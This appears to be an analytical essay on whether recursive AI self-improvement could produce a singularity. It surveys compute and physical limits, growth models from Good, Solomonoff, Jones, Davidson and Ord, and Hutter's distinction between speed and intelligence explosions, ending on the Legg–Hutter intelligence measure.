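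The existing stock of AI hardware is still small by Kurzweil's measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that hardware equal to 16 million of Nvidia's H100 chips was running at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so this hardware matched 1.6 million brains at 10^16 operations per second each, or 160 million at 10^14.

### Physical limits

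Physics allows far more computing than anyone does today. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A reply to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* puts the practical minimum above 100kT, more than 140 times Landauer's minimum, because a circuit has to overcome random thermal noise.

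Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip, draws 1,100 watts and performs 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, so each operation takes about 2.4 × 10^−13 joules. That is 85 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit. But an operation erases many bits. If it erases 100, a rough guess, the chip uses about 850,000 times the theoretical minimum and 6,000 times the practical one. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per watt in Nvidia's best chips has risen by 55 percent a year. At that rate, chips would reach the practical limit in about 20 years and the theoretical one in about 31.

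Landauer's limit would begin to matter at about the time Kurzweil set for the singularity. His threshold of 10^35 calculations per second would need at least 3 × 10^16 watts if each calculation erased 100 bits. That is more than 1,000 times humanity's present energy use and about a sixth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle get below this limit, but it takes extra steps and space.

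Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change from one state to a completely distinct one, where h is Planck's constant. A computer that could use all the energy in a kilogram of matter could make 5 × 10^50 such changes per second, the figure the physicist Seth Lloyd gave for an "ultimate laptop". Hans Bremermann's older limit is a quarter of that. Even 10^35 calculations per second is so far below both limits that neither affects a forecast for this century. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil put the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second.

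### Factories and power stations

Manufacturing limits are much closer. Chips have kept getting faster since 2019, the latest date Kurzweil gave for the end of Moore's law. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 years between 2007 and 2025. Smaller transistors explain only part of this gain. Native 16-bit arithmetic and special circuits for multiplying matrices raised speed about tenfold after 2016, and lower precision raised it further. Gains from lower precision are limited, because precision can be halved only twice more after it reaches 4 bits, to 2 bits and then 1.

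Designers have also made chips bigger, until they approached the largest area that printing equipment can pattern at once. Nvidia now joins two pieces of silicon into one processor. More silicon adds speed, but it also adds cost and heat. The launch price of Nvidia's best chips has risen by 23 percent a year, and their power consumption has risen from 171 to 1,100 watts. Their speed has grown slightly more slowly than that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Moore's law was at its peak. This progress also depends on a growing number of chip researchers.

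Memory also limits progress, because the rate at which a chip can fetch data per dollar has risen by only about 8 percent a year, and fast circuits are increasingly idle until data arrives. The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected next would shorten the distance data has to travel. But stacking does not make each transistor more efficient, so most of a deep stack would have to stay switched off to avoid overheating.

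Electricity may run short before ideas for new chips do. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency by 55 percent, demand for power rises about tenfold every five years. That would mean 100 gigawatts around 2031 and 1,000 around 2036, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so construction alone need not stop growth this decade, but the power stations and grids to supply it would have to expand far faster than they ever have.

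## When self-improving machines would produce runaway growth

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so most recent arguments for a sudden rise in machine capability focus on software. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement increases their capacity to make the next one, even without more chips. Whether this produces runaway growth depends on how much each round of improvement adds, how much harder it makes the next round, and how long each round takes.

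### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In a passage Ord quotes, Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

Good's reasoning supports the weaker conclusion that the machine could design a better one. Even if every successor could do the same, intelligence might keep rising forever but only by a small total amount. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent better than its designers, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. The machines would then never become more than about 21 percent better than the original designers.

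The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a stronger premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He divided the argument into stages. "AI" is machine intelligence at the human level, "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. To get from AI to AI+, people need a method of building intelligence that they can extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not such a method, because parents cannot revise the process to get a more intelligent result the way programmers can revise a program.

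Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis" to get from AI+ to AI++. Under this thesis, a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent better than its designers can then build one 10 percent better than itself. After 49 such steps, the machine is more than 100 times as capable as the people who started the process.

Chalmers thought the gains might well get larger. He reasoned that Alan Turing was not vastly different from an average person, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and an average person's would have led to nothing comparable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Turing worked when the field was new, and someone equally able today would find the basic discoveries already made. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that proportionate gains would continue for long.

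The thesis also does not specify a speed. If each generation of machines takes ten years to build, 49 generations take almost five centuries, but at a week each they take less than a year. At any constant pace, gains of 10 percent per generation are ordinary exponential growth. Runaway growth requires the percentage gains to rise from one generation to the next, the generations to get shorter, or both.

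### Solomonoff's halving times

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of machine learning theory, had already modelled progressively shorter generations in 1985. In Ord's account of the model, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then AIs take over the research. They run on the computers they improve, so each time computing speed doubles, they think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time.

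| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since AI took over | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | about 1 million |

The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is exactly 4, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The doubling times don't have to shrink this fast, since Moravec found that a quadratic speed-up is enough. If the first generation of machines takes two years, and the second is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on, all the generations together take about 3.3 years.

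A linear speed-up is not enough to produce infinitely many generations in a finite time. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first and the third three times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, which add up to infinity. This process would still look like a runaway to anyone living through it, because it would complete 82 generations in the first ten years and more than 12,000 in the next ten.

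Solomonoff's model is unrealistic in two ways. In the 20th row of his table, the AI researchers have two minutes to design a new kind of chip, make it and move onto it. The model also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research, whereas the chip industry has needed more and more researchers and money for each one. If the only change to the model were a six-month minimum for each doubling, the researchers would reach that limit with the third doubling, and growth would be exponential from then on. After ten years computers would be about 65,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times at the human pace.

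### More researchers against harder ideas

Economists have since replaced the assumption of constant effort. They start with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Ord writes as follows:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of computing can do. L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity.

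The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them try the same things or wait for one another. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by 29 percent each time efficiency doubles. Progress therefore cannot stay exponential with a fixed number of human researchers.

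Now let AI do all the research. The number of AI researchers depends on the computing power available for them, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it:

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the basic growth equation with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. When software efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If λ exceeds β, each doubling takes less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date.

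In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson summarise this contest by the ratio λ/β, which they call r. The ratio is not the growth exponent, although both are above 1 in the same cases. The translation is:

growth exponent = 1 + β(λ/β − 1)

A ratio of 1.2 gives a growth exponent of 1.1 if β is 0.5, but only 1.05 if β is 0.25. A ratio above 1 therefore means that growth would run away, but the ratio alone doesn't determine how soon. The next table assumes that β is 0.5 and that, when AI takes over, software efficiency is growing at a rate that would double it in a year.

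| Ratio λ/β | Growth exponent | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.66 | 10 times | 35 times | never |
| 0.83 | 0.915 | 21 times | 230 times | never |
| 1 | 1 | 32 times | 1,024 times | never |
| 1.05 | 1.025 | 38 times | 2,000 times | 58 years |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3,100 times | already infinite | 5.8 years |

Ratios slightly above and slightly below 1 lead to similar results for years. The debate over whether the ratio exceeds 1 is about whether growth would ever become infinite, which matters less in the first decade than how fast growth starts.

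### Estimates of the ratio

The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Researchers can estimate it by comparing how fast the two have grown. If efficiency has grown steadily and doubled as often as effort, the ratio is 1.

The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes a study of Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve in public. The volunteers measure how much each adopted change raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of tests volunteers ran on proposed changes. They got a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is well within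 the range of error.

Epoch AI also made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of the ratio was above 1 in all four fields, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a ratio below 1 in any of them. Each estimate rests on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers. The data for two of the fields also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The equation L = CA works only if doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The vision data measure reductions in the computing needed to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure reductions in the experience a system needs. Neither reduction necessarily lowers the computing needed to run the finished system.

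Language models matter most for the argument, and two ways of measuring research effort put them on different sides of the threshold. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) describe both in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, the ratio for language models was above 1, as was its entire 90 percent range. They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models grew threefold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it takes about two thirds of the research budget. These figures imply a ratio of about 0.96.

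Both measures leave out research effort outside OpenAI. The company's models draw on university research, and language models use residual connections, a design element from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own. If so, total effort doubled less often than their figures imply, and the true ratio is higher.

A larger correction lowers the estimates. Better software supplies more AI researchers, but they still need computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research depends on computing and labour in the proportions of that budget, and the supply of computing stays fixed, every estimate of the ratio should fall by two thirds. That brings all of them below 1, and the one for OpenAI to about 0.32. If nothing can replace experiments, even a very high ratio does not produce an explosion.

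The estimates therefore don't settle which side of the threshold AI research is on, and more data of the same kind may not help much. Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. If the workforce grows a thousandfold in a month, the equation predicts almost immediate results, even though some experiments have to wait for others to finish. It also counts researchers without regard to ability. A million more copies of a weak model might contribute nothing, while one much better model might find ideas that no number of weaker ones would. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

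Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A laboratory could give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each group improves the software. It could also check whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. The most informative tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organisations could run them.

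### When other kinds of research join in

Growth could run away even if software research could not sustain it alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Two feedback loops in their model can offset diminishing returns. One is technological, as when better software helps to design better chips. The other is economic, since higher output pays for more research.

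Several feedback loops can produce runaway growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. As a simplified example, suppose AI systems do research on both software and chips, and society spends a constant amount on chips. Doubling the AI workforce eventually produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.3 doublings of computing power per dollar. Neither improvement would cause runaway growth by itself. But the size of the workforce depends on the product of the two, so each doubling of the workforce leads to 1.1 more doublings, and growth accelerates without limit.

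Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. It produced a singularity within six years when AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They also found that tasks machines cannot yet do would delay the singularity but not prevent it, provided that automation spreads quickly enough.

This makes the case for accelerating growth stronger than the software estimates alone suggest. Epoch AI likewise considers growth much easier to achieve from software and hardware together than from software alone. The date is less convincing. Chip design can speed up as soon as an AI designer improves, but companies still have to build the factories, and the economic loop runs only as fast as investors can turn profits into equipment.

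### Growth between exponential and infinite

The models so far assume that the speed of progress is a power of A. Under that assumption, any growth that stays faster than exponential must reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this follows from the chosen formula and need not be true of self-improvement in general.

Let f(A) be the speed of progress at capability A, whatever its formula. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which capability becomes infinite:

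t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The model has a singularity if the sum is finite. If the sum is infinite, capability may still pass every level, but passing them all takes unlimited time. A singularity also requires the speed to stay above zero, because a process that stops at one level never reaches the next.

Suppose a machine's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of f(A) per year. If f(A) = A², the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes 8.3 months, so infinitely many doublings would take an infinite amount of time.

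The double exponential, f(A) = A log A, is between these two. Starting from 2, A is squared every 8.3 months, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Doublings get faster, but A never reaches infinity because that would take infinitely many squarings at 8.3 months each.

| Speed of progress | Resulting growth | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A^0.999 | Roughly t^1000 | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
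| A log A | Double exponential | No |
| A log A log(log A) | Triple exponential | No |
| A(log A)² | Eventually faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Hyperbolic | Yes |
| e^A | Slower than any hyperbola until the last moment | Yes |

Ord gives a case in which A log A could arise naturally. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity grows in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Total progress, summed over all A researchers, is then proportional to A log A.

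In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil, who rejected infinite knowledge, preferred the same form, A log A, and justified it in the same way. As long as progress is continuous, though, this equation is a special case. A little duplicated effort or a slight rise in the difficulty of research could make growth slower than A log A, and slightly stronger feedback would make it infinite. Ord would have treated the equation as a minor case if real feedback loops were continuous.

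### Why generation times decide the matter

Real improvements arrive in steps. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough. In AI, however, training an improved model can take months, and the model cannot help build its successor until it works.

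The difference is large even in a simple example. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation makes A infinite after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² to the existing capability only when it is finished, A is 2 after one year.

| Year | Capability | Average doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
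| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

On the date when the continuous model reaches infinity, capability has only doubled. It then grows enormously but stays finite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any number of years and each adds a finite amount. Whether capability becomes infinite depends on the generation time, which Ord defines as the time one turn of the feedback loop takes, and here the generation time stays constant. The doubling times do shrink, and anyone who looked only at them might expect infinity some time in year 6.

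Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves that a model of this kind has a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many stages of a race.
2. The gains in capability add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

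If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations are complete by any date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, all the generations are complete by a finite date, and capability passes every level before then.

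Under the theorem, the gains can stay the same or even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. But the generation times must approach zero quickly. Durations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in Moravec's linear case, shrink slightly too slowly. If a process fails the Zeno condition even by a little, larger gains can't make up for it.

Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, which never has a singularity, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, which does have one, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to A. But this classification can mean little in practice, and a government would have far more to fear from the first process. If A starts at 1 in that process, it has 620 digits after four generations, or just over two years. The second process reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, yet by the end of year 100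 it has added only about 516 to A.

A singularity therefore looks much less likely than continuous models suggest, because it would require the time between generations to shrink to zero. Some loops in AI development are already short, such as a system rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the whole, so an AI system that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes unless the model improves too.

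Better systems could shorten some of the longer loops. Ord discusses a case from Eth and Davidson in which each generation of AI makes training and running the next one slightly faster. If this continued forever, it could satisfy the Zeno condition, but Eth and Davidson don't expect it to. Some minimum time for training and testing would remain. Progress might also lengthen a generation. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that large gains in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

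### The likely phases of an explosion

Ord expects that if generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, growth will go through four phases. At first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

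Suppose each generation of AI systems doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The generation times then add up to ten years, at which point capability becomes infinite. If no generation can take less than a month, growth is unchanged for the first 9.2 years, during which 24 generations raise capability 17 million-fold. After that, capability doubles every month, so by year ten it has risen about 8.6 billion-fold instead of becoming infinite.

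Some of these phases may not occur. If the ceiling in this example were a millionfold gain, capability would begin to level off during the ninth year, before the generation time reached its minimum, so there would be no second exponential phase. The outcome also depends on how much each generation adds. If each generation added a fixed amount of capability instead of doubling it, growth would approach a straight line once the generation time stopped falling.

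The ceiling could be far below the limits of physics or of intelligence itself. Ord mentions that the best possible neural network may use computing power much less efficiently than some undiscovered design. Training data may also lack the information needed for certain skills. Explosions that began with different kinds of AI could therefore stop at different levels, and none would have to produce an almost all-knowing machine.

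A much weaker feedback loop could still be hard to manage. If AI made research ten times as fast and the effect never grew, there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Why no finite record can settle the question

The blow-up integral and the Zeno condition both depend on what happens all the way to infinity, but measurements cover only a limited range. Suppose capability, A, grows at a rate of A² per year until it reaches 100, and at 100A per year afterwards. Up to that level, nobody could distinguish this process from one that follows A² throughout. Beyond it, the process that still follows A² becomes infinite in less than four days, while the one that switched to 100A keeps doubling every two and a half days forever. Similarly, growth that has been perfectly exponential so far could follow a steeper formula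 at higher levels and reach infinity in a finite time.

A growth rate that rises every month does not prove either that growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, an economist who used the standard equation would infer hyperbolic growth. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, capability would instead grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The percentage growth rate would rise without limit, but capability would still be finite at every date.

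Ord still counts such measurements as evidence. A runaway becomes more likely if doubling capability has more than doubled the speed of progress over a wide range, and less likely if it has less than doubled it. But measurements are rough, and near the threshold tiny differences decide the outcome. In the table above, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.05 means that software efficiency eventually becomes infinite, yet after five years the gain is 38 times instead of 32.

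Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, but a singularity would appear on both at the same date.

When a scale has a maximum, a measure derived from it can become infinite without the system gaining unlimited ability. An AI system that completes 99 percent of its tasks correctly makes one mistake in 100 tasks on average, and at 99.9 percent it makes one in 1,000. At 100 percent the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. The time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation group METR, rates systems by the length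 of the tasks they can complete, and it could become infinite in the same way. Ord observes that even an infinite horizon would not show that a system could learn new skills as people do, or had any creativity.

Generation times avoid some of these problems because they can be measured in calendar time, without any scale of intelligence. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long each generation takes, separately for the main stage of training and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling, the percentage growth rate could keep rising only if the percentage gain per generation grew. A steady fall, however, would not prove that a singularity was coming.

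## Hutter on speed, intelligence and its limits

Most models of self-improving AI measure how much research machines can do, but more research is not necessarily more intelligent research. Hutter examined this distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's 2010 article. Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence. He argued that certain mental abilities go along with it, and that if those abilities can explode, intelligence might too. Hutter mostly agreed, but asked what exactly would explode and whether anyone would notice.

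In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counts Hutter among about four commentators who wholeheartedly consider a singularity likely. Hutter accepts Solomonoff's argument that computing speed would rise rapidly once AI researchers ran on the computers they were improving. He thinks the most likely obstacle is unwillingness to go ahead, though he does not consider it very likely. But he doubts that faster computing leads to greater intelligence, so he distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", a rapid rise in computing resources that makes machines think faster but not necessarily better.

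Hutter imagines software minds in a virtual world, such as scans of human brains living in something like the online world Second Life. He calls them "insiders", and the ordinary people watching them "outsiders". The paper closes with predictions that he admits are speculative:

1. This century may see a technological explosion big enough to deserve the name "singularity".
2. By default, it would produce a virtual society of interacting software agents, on computers whose power grows hyperbolically.
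3. A speed explosion would be inevitable, but an intelligence explosion would not.
4. Insiders would not necessarily notice the explosion, because they would speed up along with their world.
5. Outsiders would soon be unable to recognise it as an explosion of intelligence.
6. Competition would breed more and more intelligent agents, perhaps ending in a society of the most intelligent agents possible.
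7. Long before that, the value of an individual life would fall sharply.

### What outsiders would see

In an inward explosion, insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Robots in factories build the machines from the insiders' designs. People think too slowly to contribute much, and soon they can only watch. For a while they can record events in the virtual world and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. If insiders live 1,000 times as fast as people, the events of one calendar day in their world take almost three years to watch at a human pace. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up either, and outsiders can measure only coarse properties such as heat.

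Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only so much. Hutter thinks connecting brains to computers would help only temporarily. Only the artificial part could keep growing, so the person would gradually become an insider.

In an outward explosion, computers take up more and more matter without becoming more efficient. Outsiders then have to compete with them for resources. Hutter expects outsiders to lose and flee, until the virtual world expands too fast for anyone to escape. An inward explosion stops when computers are as good as physics allows, and an outward one stops when no usable matter is left within reach. Computing is now growing in both ways, as chips get faster and companies build more of them.

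In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson called the paper the best of the responses he had read, apart from his own. He learned little from it, but found Hutter relatively savvy about society. He disagreed with Hutter about the fate of outsiders. He argued that foragers found farming societies harder to understand as they changed faster, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but neither group reached a sharp boundary where understanding became impossible. Farmers did quickly displace foragers from good land, but industry left most farmland alone for many of its own doubling times. Hanson sees no reason for a new kind of economy to take over old land quickly unless it depends on land.

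This is a good objection to Hutter's sharp boundary, but it should give outsiders little reassurance. Hanson himself had suggested that the next economy might double every one to three weeks. At two weeks per doubling, 50 doublings would take less than two years. Computing on a large enough scale would also need land or something like it, because machines need energy and have to get rid of heat.

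### Whether an advanced society looks like noise

Hutter supports his claim about outsiders with an argument from information theory. Insiders have good reasons to compress their data, since compression saves memory and reveals regularities. A compression program replaces patterns with shorter descriptions, so a trillion zeros can become a brief instruction to print a zero a trillion times. The shortest possible version has no pattern left, because a better program could use any remaining pattern to shorten it further. Anyone who doesn't know how to unpack this version can't tell it from a series of coin tosses. Hutter suggests that a society might look more and more like random noise from outside as its intelligence increases.

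He adds that too much information can also amount to none. A library of every possible book contains no information, because a short program could print all the books and a reader would still have to know which one to choose.

The argument shows at most that outsiders could not read the insiders' data. Even this would require the insiders to compress their data almost perfectly, and they could never be sure they had, because no program can find the shortest description of every piece of data. The insiders would also have to send out designs that factories could follow.

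Outsiders would see the physical changes that insiders made. Someone who intercepts an encrypted phone call hears noise, but can still tell that somebody has built a telephone network. Hutter concedes that outsiders would witness "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter", but doubts that they would connect it with intelligence. Chalmers is more inclined to think that they would notice an explosion, because even an inward one would probably have effects outside.

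Outsiders could also test the insiders with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Anyone with a computer can confirm the two prime factors of a 1,000-digit number by multiplying them, without knowing how someone found them. Mathematical proofs can work the same way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention AI-written proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof of a famous conjecture would be evidence of great ability even if nobody understood it.

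Such tests work only if the insiders answer, and outsiders cannot grade abilities beyond the hardest problems they know how to check. Outsiders also could not tell from a correct answer whether the insiders had thought better or just faster. They could therefore detect something extremely capable, but might be unable to tell how far its intelligence had risen or whether it was still rising.

### What insiders would notice

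Suppose extra computing power speeds up the whole virtual world, including everyone in it. A conversation that used to take an hour takes a second of real time, but the speakers think faster by the same factor, so it still feels like an hour to them. Insiders would notice the change only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down.

For example, suppose the speed doubles after each year that the insiders experience. Their first year takes one calendar year, their second takes six months and their third takes three months. An endless future for the insiders would fit into two calendar years. During their eleventh year, less than nine hours would pass outside. Hutter calls this the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, but a distant observer sees them slow down and never cross the edge.

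Chalmers replies that the speed-up would probably be uneven. Some processes in the insiders' world would keep their old pace, so insiders could compare the faster ones with them. New algorithms would also change how insiders thought, and they might notice the change even if everything else sped up together.

Hutter's own scenario contains a process of the first kind, because the insiders depend on factories in the physical world for more computing power. If a batch of chips takes three months to make and the insiders live 1,000 times as fast as people, they wait 250 years by their own clocks. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on living things, economies and the weather, which have to run in real time unless they can be simulated accurately enough. Insiders could fail to notice the speed-up only if they took no part in causing it and never looked outside.

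Hutter also considers a virtual world with a fixed amount of computing power. Its society could still change, and might go through sudden upheavals, but he finds an intelligence explosion implausible there even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this view, which conflicts with the idea of a software-only explosion that researchers now debate. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. After ten years at that rate, the same result would take about 1/59,000 as much computing. A fixed supply of computers still leaves a lot of room for improvement, though this does not show that an explosion on such hardware is likely.

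### Speeding up only the agent or only its surroundings

Speed can affect the quality of decisions when an agent and its environment speed up by different amounts. A faster agent in an unchanged environment has more time to think about each observation. A chess player given an hour per move instead of a minute will usually play better, but extra time doesn't let a card player see the other players' cards. Hutter suspects that extra thought eventually stops helping when information is limited, though he is less sure of this than of the limit in the opposite case.

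If only the environment speeds up, the effect is the same as slowing down the agent. Hutter gives the example of a worker whose slow colleagues suddenly start answering immediately. The worker can make better-informed decisions, until answers arrive faster than anyone could read them.

Computing power can also run more agents instead of faster ones. Each agent is then no more intelligent than before, but a larger society may produce more inventions per year. Hutter accepts that the society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he doubts that intelligence keeps rising with size, because large groups of people do not clearly make better decisions than small ones.

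| What increases | Effect on decisions | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the agents and their world together | None | There is no gain to limit |
| Speed of the agent only | More thought for each observation | The information available |
| Speed of the environment only | More information for each decision, but less thought | How much the agent can process |
| Number of agents | Each decides as before, but the group may invent more | How well the agents work together |

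Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, discuss the popular argument that no amount of speed creates intelligence. They report Toby Walsh's version, in which a dog that thinks faster and faster will still never beat a decent human chess player, but they do not find it conclusive. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person could do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day, which would make it very hard to control. It might also start with abilities that the dog lacks, particularly if it were a copy of a human brain.

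Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists achieved in years. He thinks it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if it used no better method of thinking. He suggests distinguishing gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then choosing which to call intelligence.

The distinction between speed and intelligence works well for two programs that always give the same answers, one faster than the other. Hutter recognises that it fits many AI programs less neatly, because they search more when they have more computing power and so find better answers. On faster hardware, such a program makes more intelligent decisions in the same time with the same algorithm. Other programs stop improving after a while, however much computing power they get.

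Hutter thought that if AI had progressed mainly through better hardware, and speed had nothing to do with intelligence, machines with human-level intelligence might still be far off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper computing and higher spending together multiplied the available hardware by about 3.75 a year over the past decade, while better algorithms contributed the factor of three mentioned above. Hardware has therefore mattered somewhat more than algorithms, but it has not been the main source of progress in the way Hutter feared.

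### The Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter needs a definition of intelligence to say what could explode besides speed. He considers reasoning insufficient, because a program that prints true statements without using them is not very intelligent. He concludes that intelligence requires goals, and adopts a definition that he and Shane Legg had already formalized mathematically. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

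An environment can be any game, task or world that a computer could simulate. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent replies with actions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

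The agent's intelligence is its average performance, weighted towards simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ), which never exceeds 1, is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts about 1,000 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

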